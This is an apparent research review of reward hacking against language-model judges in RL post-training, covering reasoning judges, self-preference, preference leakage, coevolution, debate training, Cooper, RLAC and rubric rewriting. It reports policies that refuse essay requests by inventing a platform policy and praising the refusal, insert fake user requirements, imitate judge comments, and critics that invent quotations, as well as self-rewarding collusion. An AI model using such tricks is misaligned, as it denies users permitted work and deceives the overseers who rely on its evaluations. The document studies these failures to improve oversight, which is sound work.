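Size alone is a poor guide when choosing between judges from different model families. Within each family, policies exploited the larger judge less deeply, but among judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the depth of exploitation ranged from 0.37 for Qwen to 0.85 for OLMo. Wang also tried to predict depth from statistics measured before training. The most promising statistic ordered two of the three pairs of new judges correctly, while plain AUC ordered all three correctly. With only three judges, a random ordering would do as well as AUC one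 time in six.

### Reasoning judges that seemed to work

Wang's judges all gave their verdicts without reasoning first. Writing out the sum of 5, 8 and 28 would probably have shown that it isn't 31, so reasoning is an obvious remedy to try.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, by researchers at Meta and Yale, tested this on general instructions without answer keys. As in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, a larger model served as the gold standard in place of human judgment. This model, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from 0 to 9. The researchers used about 164,000 of its scores to fine-tune Qwen3 models as judges. The non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to output the score directly. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold standard's written reasoning, then trained with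 reinforcement learning to match its scores.

Three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters were trained against these fixed judges for up to 1,200 steps. Every policy trained against a non-reasoning judge ended up severely reward hacking, whatever the judge's size. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from the training judge while their gold-standard score fell. Larger judges delayed the hacking and generally led to a higher peak in the gold-standard score.

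Two common remedies failed with the 14-billion-parameter judge. The researchers added KL penalties of four strengths to training, and the policy hacked the judge in every case. They also gave the judge a rubric for each prompt, written by the gold standard. The rubrics raised the judge's agreement with the gold standard, but the policies still hacked it.

Policies trained against reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters kept improving their gold-standard scores, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The usual chart of overoptimization would therefore show no sign of the problem with these judges.

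The researchers inspected more than 100 outputs, and all of them followed the same strategy. In one example, the prompt asked for at least 350 words about which habits to change to become successful. The model trained from Llama 3.1 8B refused, citing a platform rule against writing essays. It marked its response as finished, added a note praising the refusal, and made up a policy that banned exactly what the user had asked for. In its reasoning, gpt-oss-120b treated the invented policy as real and concluded that the refusal deserved about a 9.

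The gold standard's prompt already included an instruction to look for answers written to get a high score and rate them as very poor. The researchers changed the prompt's format, wording and structure, and added rules aimed at this particular pattern, including in the system message, but none of these changes worked.

The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from Gemini 2.0 Flash, the Llama policy scored 89.6%, between OpenAI's o3 (92.4%) and Gemini 2.5 (85.2%). On the benchmark's harder technical prompts, the policy scored 39.1%.

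Pairwise judging made the exploitation worse. The researchers trained another Llama policy against an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge that compared answers two at a time, which took about six times as long. This policy scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the technical prompts, close to o3's scores on both. It inserted new requirements into its answers as though the user had asked for them, and then met them. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as real and mark down the other answer for missing them. Raina and colleagues had found that pairwise comparisons resisted short attack phrases, but this exploit depends on there being a competing answer.

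### Did the judges learn the gold standard's mistakes?

Other versions of the experiment suggest why the exploit also worked on the gold standard. Agreement here means Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Judge | Agreement with gold standard | Policies' gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.88 | Fell in the end |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 0.90 | Fell in the end |
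| 4B, imitated the gold standard's reasoning | 0.86 | Kept rising |
| 8B, imitated the gold standard's reasoning | 0.89 | Kept rising |
| 4B, reasoned without imitation | 0.85 | Fell in the end |
| 8B, reasoned without imitation | 0.86 | Fell in the end |

The two 4-billion-parameter judges in the table both reasoned before scoring and agreed with the gold standard almost equally well. But the policies' gold scores kept rising until the end of training only with the judge that had imitated the gold standard's reasoning.

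The amount of reasoning also mattered. The researchers trained 8-billion-parameter judges on shorter reasoning from the gold standard, averaging 43 or 200 tokens instead of 982. Policies hacked the 43-token judge most severely. The 200-token judge produced stronger policies, but on average they didn't match those trained with the 982-token judge.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* concludes that a judge needs access to the gold standard's reasoning to be effective. Given what the policies wrote, another explanation of the results seems at least as likely. A judge that learns to imitate the gold standard's reasoning also learns its mistakes, so an exploit that works on the judge also works on the gold standard. A judge trained only on scores may learn far fewer of those mistakes, which would explain why exploits of the non-reasoning judges didn't fool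 the gold standard.

The result closest to the question of off-the-shelf judges is in an appendix, where the researchers used the original Qwen3-4B, with reasoning but no fine-tuning, as the judge. The scores it gave the policies rose quickly, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b, the gold standard, improved only slightly. By that standard, the untuned judge did far worse than the fine-tuned one. But the policy trained with the fine-tuned judge had stopped doing what users asked, so the gold-standard scores don't show which judge was safer.

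### A curve that never turns down

Think of each judge's score as a sum of three parts:

training judge's score = true quality + shared error + its own error

evaluating judge's score = true quality + shared error + its own error

Suppose that during training, true quality falls by 4 points, the error the two judges share grows by 6, and the training judge's own error grows by 2. The training judge's score then rises by 4 and the evaluating judge's by 2, even though the policy has gotten worse. The evaluating judge's score falls only if quality falls faster than the shared error grows, or if that judge's own error becomes less favorable to the policy.

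The usual test for overoptimization therefore misses exploits that also work on the evaluating judge. A developer who relied on gpt-oss-120b would have stopped the runs with non-reasoning judges and kept the policy that refuses to write essays.

For the same reason, we still don't know whether reasoning judges resist longer. The slow improvement over the first 700 steps or more may have been real, but it was measured only by a judge that the policy later fooled. Wang avoided this problem by using an answer key, because a confident tone or an invented rule doesn't affect how it marks an answer. The key still made some mistakes. In a sample of accepted answers that it had marked wrong, it had misread about 6%.

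### Judges that favour their relatives

Research on self-preference, the tendency of a judge to favour its own outputs, gives some idea of how often two judges share errors. A strong model may rate its own answers highly because they are good, which makes bias hard to separate from quality.

In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), judges from four open-weight families compared answers from the same four families, and no model judged its own answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen answers 62.0% of the available wins, while the other three judges gave them 54.4%, so the Qwen judge favoured its own family by 7.6 points. Comparing the 62.0% with the average of 46.0% that the Qwen judge gave the other families would put the bias at 16 points, but this ignores the other judges' preference for Qwen's answers. The Yi judge favoured its own family by about as much as Qwen's did. It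 looked unbiased because it gave Yi answers about half the wins, but the other judges gave them only 42.1%. Compared with the other judges, the judges from all four families showed a bias of between 3.4 and 8.4 points towards their own family.

Familiarity may be part of the reason. Judges assigned about twice as much probability per token to text from their own model family as to text from other families, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%.

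Newer models show the same pattern. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 questions from practising doctors, then rank all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote which. They measured bias as the average rank an answer got from the other seven judges, minus the rank it got from the model that wrote it. All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average, with a range from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

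How often a judge prefers its own answers can be a poor measure of its bias. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above competitors' 99.4% of the time, but the other judges also ranked them first overall, and its bias was 0.97 places. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answers above competitors' only 18.8% of the time but still placed them slightly too high. Removing the rubric barely changed the average bias, and revealing the authors' names reduced it by about 8%, so the judges were probably responding to something in the text itself.

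Doctors haven't finished checking these answers, so a judge could be right where the other seven are wrong. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) avoids this doubt by using criteria that a program can check. It reports how often each judge passed an answer on a criterion the answer had failed. On coding problems, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to make this mistake for its own code as for code from other families, and gpt-oss-120b was six times as likely. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge in that test, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so accuracy evidently doesn't remove the bias. On a test of instruction following, more reasoning effort didn't reduce it either.

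Not every judge has this bias. *Play Favorites* (2025) found it in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, almost none of it in older Claude models, and the opposite bias in Llama 3 8B. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), judges from two families that were given a detailed rubric scored each other's answers about as highly as their own, though the test included only one model from each family.

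Self-preference affects training less directly than leaderboards, because GRPO cancels any bonus that all of a policy's answers receive. The bias matters when some answers sound more like the judge's own writing than others do. Training would then move the policy toward that style, and an evaluating judge from the same family would count the change as an improvement. Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to speed up reward hacking, but they didn't train any policies to test this.

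### Preferences that pass through training data

Two models can also share preferences because one learned from the other. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned small "student" models on answers that GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each wrote to 30,000 prompts, then tested whether a judge favours its own students. If GPT-4o gives its student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% above that average. The leakage score averages this excess over the two students being compared.

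The closer the relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training data, the higher the score:

| Relationship | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Data came from a model trained on the judge's outputs | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series | 2.8% |

These figures are for GPT-4o and Gemini as the pair of data writers. For GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the score was close to zero. That could mean neither judge was biased, but the score only detects differences between the two judges, so it would also be zero if both liked the same features in both students.

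The 23.6% score came from a student that imitated the related model's answers. When the student instead learned from that model's preferences between pairs of answers, the score was 5.2%. Similarly, in the Meta experiment, judges that imitated the gold standard's reasoning shared its blind spot, while judges that learned only from its scores apparently didn't. The two experiments differ too much for this similarity to be more than suggestive.

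By the definitions in *Preference Leakage*, the reasoning judges in the Meta experiment were descendants of gpt-oss-120b, the gold standard that evaluated their policies. The researchers had avoided a Qwen gold standard because the judges were Qwen models, but training the judges on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning made them related to the gold standard anyway. GPT-4.1, the judge on Arena-Hard, also comes from OpenAI. Nobody has published enough about either OpenAI model's training to say whether the shared developer helped the exploit carry over.

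Asking a judge whether it is related to a model is unlikely to help. The judges in Li and colleagues' experiment identified their own students' answers 41% to 53% of the time when shown one answer, about as good as guessing. A small trained classifier could tell which of three students had written an answer 82% of the time. Rewriting answers to remove their style cut one pair's leakage score from 17.5% to 9.0%, so much of the shared preference seems to be about style.

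### How much a different judge helps

The usual recommendation is to use a panel of judges from several model families. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among judges from five families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it, and that including accurate judges mattered more than including varied ones.

Wang tested more directly whether exploits carry over to a judge from another family, by having a 3-billion-parameter Llama judge score wrong answers that had fooled Qwen judges during training. Exploits of the weakest Qwen judge hardly worked on the Llama judge, with depths of 0.05 and −0.18 for the two policies. Exploits of the two stronger Qwen judges worked in part, with depths between 0.07 and 0.36, although some of the answers counted as fooling the strongest judge were correct and had been wrongly marked against the answer key. Training against a stronger judge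 may therefore produce exploits that are harder for a second judge to catch.

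## When the evaluator changes during training: lessons from coevolution

Adding a second fixed judge only gives the policy another fixed target. Developers can instead let the evaluator change along with the policy, so that an exploit stops raising the policy's score soon after the policy finds it. Researchers in evolutionary computing call this arrangement coevolution and have studied it since the early 1990s. It helped them with some hard problems, but it also failed in ways that training against a fixed evaluator can't.

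An ordinary evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores each one, discards the worst and makes slightly altered copies of the best. In coevolution, a candidate's score comes from contests with a second population that is also evolving. *Rules of engagement* (Cartlidge, 2004) credits Danny Hillis with bringing the idea to prominence. Hillis wanted to evolve sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put a list of numbers in order, but the ordinary algorithm produced poor ones. He then evolved a population of test lists alongside the networks, rewarding networks for sorting the lists correctly and rewarding lists when the networks failed to sort them. According to *Creativity in Evolution*, this produced consistently better and faster sorting than evolution against a fixed set of tests.

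### How two evolving sides go wrong

In 2001, Richard Watson and Jordan Pollack devised a simple game that shows one of the failures. Each player is a pair of numbers, and higher is better for both. When two players meet, only the number on which they are closer counts, and the player with the higher value wins.

Suppose the champion is (8, 8). A challenger, (9, 3), differs from it by less on the first number (1) than on the second (5), so the first number decides and the challenger wins, 9 to 8. The next challenger, (4, 4), differs from the new champion by 5 and 1, so the second number decides and (4, 4) wins, 4 to 3. Both numbers are now half what they were at the start, even though each new champion beat the one before it. Since (8, 8) would beat (4, 4), the three players could go on replacing each other forever, a pattern called cycling that the contest results don't reveal.

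The same game shows forgetting, the loss of an ability that current opponents don't test. The player (9, 3) could have a very low second number because its contest with (8, 8) never depended on that number.

Disengagement happens when one side wins every contest. All the members of the losing population then have the same score, as do all the winners, so selection can't favor some members of either population over others. Cartlidge and Bullock (2003), in *Caring versus Sharing*, point out that random changes keep accumulating at this stage, and most random changes to a nearly optimal solution make it worse.

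Two populations can also reach a mediocre stable state, where no small change helps either side even though much better solutions exist. Sometimes they get there because the players collude, keeping their scores up by not testing each other. For example, two chess programs that learn only by playing each other could both survive without improving by steering every game to an early draw.

### Keeping old opponents and restraining the stronger side

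Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew proposed a "hall of fame", an archive of past champions that new players must also face. In the numbers game, (4, 4) would have to beat both (9, 3) and (8, 8), and it would lose to (8, 8). The archive would not have stopped (9, 3), because (8, 8) was then the only past champion. In experiments with such archives, newer individuals got better at beating their ancestors, but in some cases they lost to individuals that had evolved without an archive.

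An archive does little about disengagement, so Cartlidge and Bullock tried holding back the stronger side. They call its members parasites and reduce their "virulence" by giving the most credit to a parasite that wins many of its contests but not all of them. One formula with this effect is

fitness = 2(x/v) − (x/v)²

where x is the share of contests won and v is the share that earns the most. With v = 0.75, a parasite that wins three quarters of its contests has a fitness of 1, and one that wins them all has 0.89, the same as one that wins half. The weaker side therefore keeps meeting opponents that some of its members can beat. Cartlidge and Bullock found that moderation also made evolution less likely to stop at a mediocre stable state.

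Choosing v is difficult because the risk of disengagement differs between systems and changes over time. In *Autonomous virulence adaptation improves coevolutionary optimization*, Cartlidge and Ait-Boudaoud therefore adjust v continuously during the run.

### Which of these failures a fixed judge avoids

A fixed judge can't forget, because nothing changes it. If it scores each answer separately, it can't take part in a cycle either, because its scores rank all possible answers in a single order. A policy whose average score keeps rising therefore never returns to where it was. In Lyu's experiments, for example, whenever one exploit replaced another, the judge accepted the new one more readily.

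A judge that compares two answers might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. If both answers come from the policy, training becomes a contest between versions of the policy, and it can cycle even though the judge never changes.

Disengagement remains a danger for any fixed judge. Suppose every player in the numbers game faces the same permanent opponent, (5, 5). The player (9, 9) beats it, and so does (6, 0), because the first number decides that contest. Both players have perfect records, so nothing favours the better one. The same thing happens to a policy when the judge gives all its answers top marks, although, unlike an evolving population, a policy without a training signal mostly stays where it is.

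The example also shows why optimizing against a fixed opponent is risky. The player (6, 0) is badly lopsided, but it succeeds because this opponent doesn't test its weakness. A changing opponent would soon have exploited it.

### Adding an opponent to a frozen judge

In August 2026, Google DeepMind published an experiment that combines a fixed judge with coevolution. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to solve competition mathematics problems and simultaneously trained a critic to argue against its solutions. The design follows a 2018 proposal by Geoffrey Irving and colleagues to train AI systems through debate.

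The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge could solve about 67% of the validation problems itself. The policy started slightly below that and soon overtook the judge. Kenton and colleagues intended this because they expect developers to use one generation of models to judge the next.

One player, Alice, writes a solution. The other, Bob, reads it and writes a critique. Both are the same model with different prompts, and both reason privately before they write. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, then decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. It does this eight times. If six of the eight verdicts favour Alice, her reward is 0.75 and Bob's is 0.25. The two rewards always add up to one, so the players can't both gain by cooperating.

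For comparison, the researchers trained the policy alone, either against the same judge or with the answer key as the reward. In all other runs, they used the answer key only to measure accuracy.

| Players | Source of reward | Peak accuracy on validation problems |
|---|---|---|
| Alice alone | Frozen judge | 72.6% |
| Alice and Bob | Frozen judge | 74.7% |
| Alice alone | Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic therefore recovered (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6), or about 45%, of the accuracy lost by using a judge instead of the answer key. The paper reports a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but this estimate treats several answers to the same problem as independent, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that it is overconfident.

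The results after the peak matter more in practice, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop. With Alice alone, the judge's reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Alice learned to insert comments that imitated the judge or Bob. These comments appeared in about 90% of her answers by the time training was 30% complete, and in almost all by 60%. She also used authoritative language and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, even though its weights and prompt hadn't changed.

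With Bob in the game, accuracy levelled off near its peak instead of falling. The judge's verdicts also stayed correlated with the truth for much longer. Alice still took mathematical shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed, but she did not go as far as in the runs without a critic.

Part of the delay may come from the training setup rather than from Bob. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep two-player training stable, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. Both changes would slow hacking even without Bob. The three runs without a critic differed only in their random seeds, so they don't show the effect of the lower rate alone. But slowing the same process wouldn't obviously produce a higher peak.

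Another experiment helps separate the two explanations. The researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Without Bob, Alice hacked this judge very quickly. Adding Bob helped, and letting Alice reply to Bob's critique helped further, bringing accuracy nearly to the level that debate had reached with the normal judge. The two debate versions presumably shared the reduced learning rate, so the benefit of the extra turn probably comes from the debate itself.

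When the policy was trained on only a fifth of the problems with the answer key as the reward, it did much better on those problems than on new ones. The gap was smaller when the judge provided the reward. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's errors are similar across problems, whereas mathematical skills are more specific, so a policy that learns to fool the judge on a few problems can fool it on others.

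### When the critic fools the judge

The critic also caused trouble at first. In early experiments with no limit on critique length, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's bias toward long text. In a post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy collapsed in these runs. In coevolutionary terms, the two sides disengaged. When Alice loses whatever she writes, a correct solution gets no more reward than a wrong one.

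The researchers fixed this by limiting Bob's critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for going over. The limit is a crude version of reduced virulence, but a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain. Even at 150 words, Bob became more aggressive, used bold text and sometimes dominated.

Bob's instructions made little difference. The default prompt told him to confirm correct solutions and said that misleading the judge would be a failure. He often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. Instead, he pointed out steps that Alice had skipped or complained about ambiguities in the wording of the problem. A different prompt that told him to argue against every solution led to the same behaviour. Against the weakened judge, he invented quotations from Alice's solution.

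Brown-Cohen and Kenton don't think dishonest critiques are a failure in themselves. Developers would keep only Alice's first answer and discard the rest of the debate, so Bob is useful as long as he makes that answer better. They compare him to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible regardless of the facts. But they admit that the capital letters and talk of "catastrophic" flaws look more like hacking the judge than good advocacy.

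The judge can limit a critic even when the critic isn't trying to mislead it. In a separate test, the researchers rewarded Bob for bringing the judge to the right verdict, whether Alice was right or wrong. He improved slowly, although he readily learned to classify the same solutions correctly when that was his only task. Bob could often identify the wrong solutions but had trouble persuading the judge.

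Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment at about the same time, and their critic also fooled the judge. The players were Qwen3-30B models working on an easier set of mathematics problems, and one version used an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge. The critic learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotive language, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In the longer version of the debate, the critic first agreed with the solution and then denounced it in its last turn, when the other player could no longer respond.

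Even so, the accuracy of the solutions kept rising, and with the weak judge it ended higher than without a critic, though these results come from a single random seed. A very poor judge can still improve accuracy because training depends on differences in reward. If a judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, correct solutions still earn four times as much on average. Disengagement would be complete only if the two rates became equal.

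Kenton and colleagues suspect that the starting models partly explain the difference between the two experiments. The Qwen model had almost mastered its problems before training, both as a solver and as a critic, so Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens to leave room for improvement. The word limits on Bob are another difference, and no experiment has tested the effects of the two separately.

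It's also unclear how much the critic needs to learn. In preliminary runs at DeepMind, frozen critics did no better than no critic, so Kenton and colleagues consider training the critic essential. But they also cite work by Gould and colleagues, who imitated debate training with best-of-n selection and found that adding a critic improved accuracy, while optimizing the critic added little.

The researchers looked for cycling by playing each checkpoint of Alice against versions of Bob from slightly earlier and later in the run, 5% of training apart. Alice visibly improved for about the first 40% of training and Bob for about the first 25%, with no clear cycles afterwards. Comparing nearby checkpoints is a weak test, since in the numbers game every champion beats its immediate predecessor. Alice's accuracy against the answer key is better evidence, because it stayed fairly level, and large cycles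 in the quality of her solutions would have made it swing.

### Will strong optimization exploit any fixed reward?

In every DeepMind set-up with a single player and a language-model judge, the policy learned to hack the judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton hypothesize that strong optimization against any fixed provider of reward, "no matter how intelligent", will find and exploit that provider's flaws unless developers add something to prevent this.

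Taken literally, this hypothesis is hard to test. Policies exploited the judge in only 12 of Lyu's 36 main runs, and Huang's hybrid checker with xVerify remained reliable for 550 steps, but a defender can reply that the optimization in those runs wasn't strong enough. Unless "strong" is defined independently of whether hacking occurs, no finite run can count against the hypothesis.

Under GRPO, an exploit spreads only if it passes more often than the policy's other answers to the same problem, so a judge can have flaws that training never exploits. But if the policy solves a problem only 1% of the time, even an exploit that passes 5% of the time could spread. On very hard problems, the judge's false-positive rate therefore has to be close to zero.

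The judge in the debate experiment was frozen, as in the comparison runs, and only the text it read before deciding changed. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a changing source of reward is the solution. If the hypothesis is right, it also applies to Bob, who was optimizing against a fixed judge and did exploit it. Debate may still work if the two players' exploits roughly cancel out and correct solutions remain easier to defend. This seems more likely in mathematics than in areas where persuasive arguments are hard to distinguish from sound ones, a limitation that Kenton and colleagues also raise.

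### Retraining the reward model

Changing the evaluator itself is the more direct approach. The oldest version retrains the reward model on the policy's latest answers between rounds of policy training. *EvoRS* (2026), which reviews the evidence on reward reliability, concludes that researchers also have to test an evaluator on the answers the policy produces during training.

The main coevolutionary risk here is forgetting. If each new reward model learns only from the latest answers, it may again overrate something the policy stopped writing two rounds ago, and the policy can return to it. Keeping the old comparisons in the training data serves the same purpose as a hall of fame. The earlier evidence that repeated rounds of human feedback slow overoptimization doesn't show whether old exploits come back.

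Retraining the evaluator can also be part of the policy's training loop. In *Evidence-Augmented Policy Optimization with Reward Co-Evolution for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026), a reward model grades the passages that a policy extracts from long documents, then trains on its own grades. This could easily reinforce its mistakes, so the method keeps only grades that are consistent with whether the final answer was right.

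### Cooper: updating the policy and reward model together

The clearest measurement of what updating the reward model can prevent comes from mathematics. In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model to compare solutions with a reference answer. They then trained small policies against it, either keeping the reward model frozen or updating it at every step.

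Each update uses a pair of solutions. The good one is a solution by the policy that a rule-based checker has accepted. This checker misses 37% of correct solutions, but 96% of those it accepts are correct. To make the bad one, a language model rewrites the good solution so that it reaches a wrong answer. The reward model then learns to widen the difference between their scores. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks:

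| Reward | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Llama 3.2, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.9% | 38.5% |
| Frozen reward model | 38.9% | 24.8% |
| Rule-based checker | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Updated reward model | 58.0% | 42.7% |

With the frozen reward model, the Qwen policy's rewards jumped to nearly 1 around step 120 and its accuracy collapsed. When the reward model was updated during training, average rewards stayed near 0.5.

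Hong and colleagues checked for forgetting by testing the reward model on a fixed benchmark throughout training. Its accuracy stayed at about 89.7%, varying by less than half a point, which suggests it forgot little. But the frozen version had scored 89.4% on the same benchmark before it failed badly as a reward. The benchmark evidently doesn't measure whatever made the updated model safe to optimize against and the frozen one unsafe.

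The reason for the improvement is also uncertain. The bad solutions are altered copies of good ones, so the reward model never trains directly on the policy's own exploits. The updates may have taught the reward model what real solutions look like, or they may have changed the reward too quickly for the policy to settle on an exploit. If the checker accepts none of the policy's solutions to a problem, the reward model has no pair to learn from. A policy that had already collapsed completely would therefore stop the updates that might have corrected it.

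The practical gain over the rule-based checker was only half a percentage point, and the method requires that checker and a set of reference answers. Also, the frozen reward model was trained, so we can't infer from its failure how an off-the-shelf judge would have done.

### RLAC: a critic with an outside check

In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced the persuadable judge of a debate with an external validator. They trained a generator to write short biographies or computer programs and a critic to find a mistake in each one. The critic names one claim that may be false, or one test that the program may fail, and the validator checks it. If the critic is right, it gets a reward of 1 and the generator gets 0. Otherwise the rewards are reversed.

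This saves a lot of checking. If an answer is acceptable only when it meets every requirement, its overall result is the lowest of all its individual results:

result = minimum over requirements c of R(c)

where R(c) is 1 if the answer meets requirement c and 0 if not. A perfect critic would always name a failed requirement if there was one, so a single check would be enough. For eight-sentence biographies by an 8-billion-parameter model, 88.9% of the claims were correct after this training, compared with 65.3% before it. Training that checked every claim reached 86.7% with almost six times as many checks, and a fixed reward model reached 72.3%. However, the same tool that validated claims during training also measured the final results, so an exploit of that tool would count as an improvement.

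In the programming task, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39%. The frozen critic had started to repeat slight variations of its earlier tests, and the generator had learned to pass them. The effect on the programs was much smaller. The generator started at 91.5% on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 problems, and reached 92.1% with the frozen critic and 93.3% with the trained one, a difference of two problems.

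The biographies came close to a mediocre stable state. With a 4-billion-parameter generator, the frozen critic led to slightly higher precision than the trained critic, with 82.5% of claims correct compared with 81.7%. But the generator got there by writing less, which a game always encourages if it punishes errors and gives no credit for content. Its biographies averaged 17.8 correct claims with the frozen critic, down from 19.6 before training, and 21.6 with the trained critic.

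The game depends on the validator. When Wu and colleagues replaced its verdicts with random ones, precision fell to 60.7%, slightly below the untrained model's 61.9%.

### Rewriting the judge's prompt

Developers can change an off-the-shelf judge by editing its prompt, without training it. *Toward Evaluative Thinking* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) presents Meta Policy Optimization, in which a second language model does this during the policy's training. The second model periodically reads a sample of the policy's answers with their scores, looks for signs of hacking or missing criteria, and rewrites the judge's rubric.

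The main test was essay writing, with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and Qwen2.5 judges of 32 and 72 billion parameters. In the adaptive runs, the second model rewrote the rubric 40 times. GPT-4o then compared essays from the finished policies, which gave these Elo ratings:

| Judge's prompt | 32-billion judge | 72-billion judge |
|---|---|---|
| Policy before training | 794 | 889 |
| Simple prompt, fixed | 984 | 1111 |
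| Prompt tuned in advance with GPT-4o, fixed | 970 | 1050 |
| Expert's prompt, fixed | 1084 | 706 |
| Rewritten during training | 1168 | 1244 |

The ratings can be compared only within a column. In the last column, the lead of 133 points over the simple prompt means winning about 68% of comparisons.

The rating of 706 comes from a policy that learned to write only a title. The 72-billion-parameter judge, using an expert prompt, often gave these titles 4 or 5 out of 5. Two repeats of the run with the same random seed also failed. The smaller judge worked well with the same prompt, and the larger judge worked well with a simpler one, so neither a larger judge nor a more careful prompt was reliably safer here.

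Policies trained with the changing rubric also sometimes hacked it. Some wrote only titles, some switched to Chinese, and others wrote very short, degenerate answers. Later rewrites of the rubric corrected these problems, so the result is evidence of recovery after an exploit, which isn't possible with a fixed prompt.

A changing rubric makes progress harder to measure, because scores may rise only because the rubric has become easier to satisfy. Kim and colleagues therefore scored 1,000 essays from different stages of training with several early and late versions of the rubric. Scores generally rose over training, and later versions gave the same essays lower scores. Comparisons with old opponents like this one can reveal cycling, and there was no obvious sign of it here. A rewrite of the rubric could still cause forgetting by dropping a criterion that had blocked an old exploit.

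The model that rewrites the rubric is fixed, and so is its prompt. An exploit that fools both that model and the judge would survive every rewrite. In some runs the same model filled both roles, which makes shared errors more likely.

### Models that judge themselves

In self-rewarding methods, the judge improves along with the policy because they are the same model. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant in which an earlier checkpoint of the policy labels pairs of answers, so developers don't need a separate annotator. DeepSeek similarly uses the policy as its own generative reward model.

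Collusion is the main risk when a model rewards its own answers. One update can make a certain kind of answer more common, and another can make the model rate that kind more highly. In a debate, the two players have opposing objectives even when they share weights, but a self-rewarding model has no such opposition. Taking the labels from an earlier checkpoint slows the collusion but doesn't eliminate it, because each new judge inherits the biases of the last.

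No experiment discussed here measures how far this goes when the judge's weights change. The closest evidence is the self-refinement study by Pan, He and colleagues, in which a model gave its own essays rising scores that human ratings didn't support. The model's weights never changed in that study, so training could not have made it a more lenient judge. Cooper and RLAC both relied on a check outside the two models, and a self-rewarding model has one only if developers supply it.
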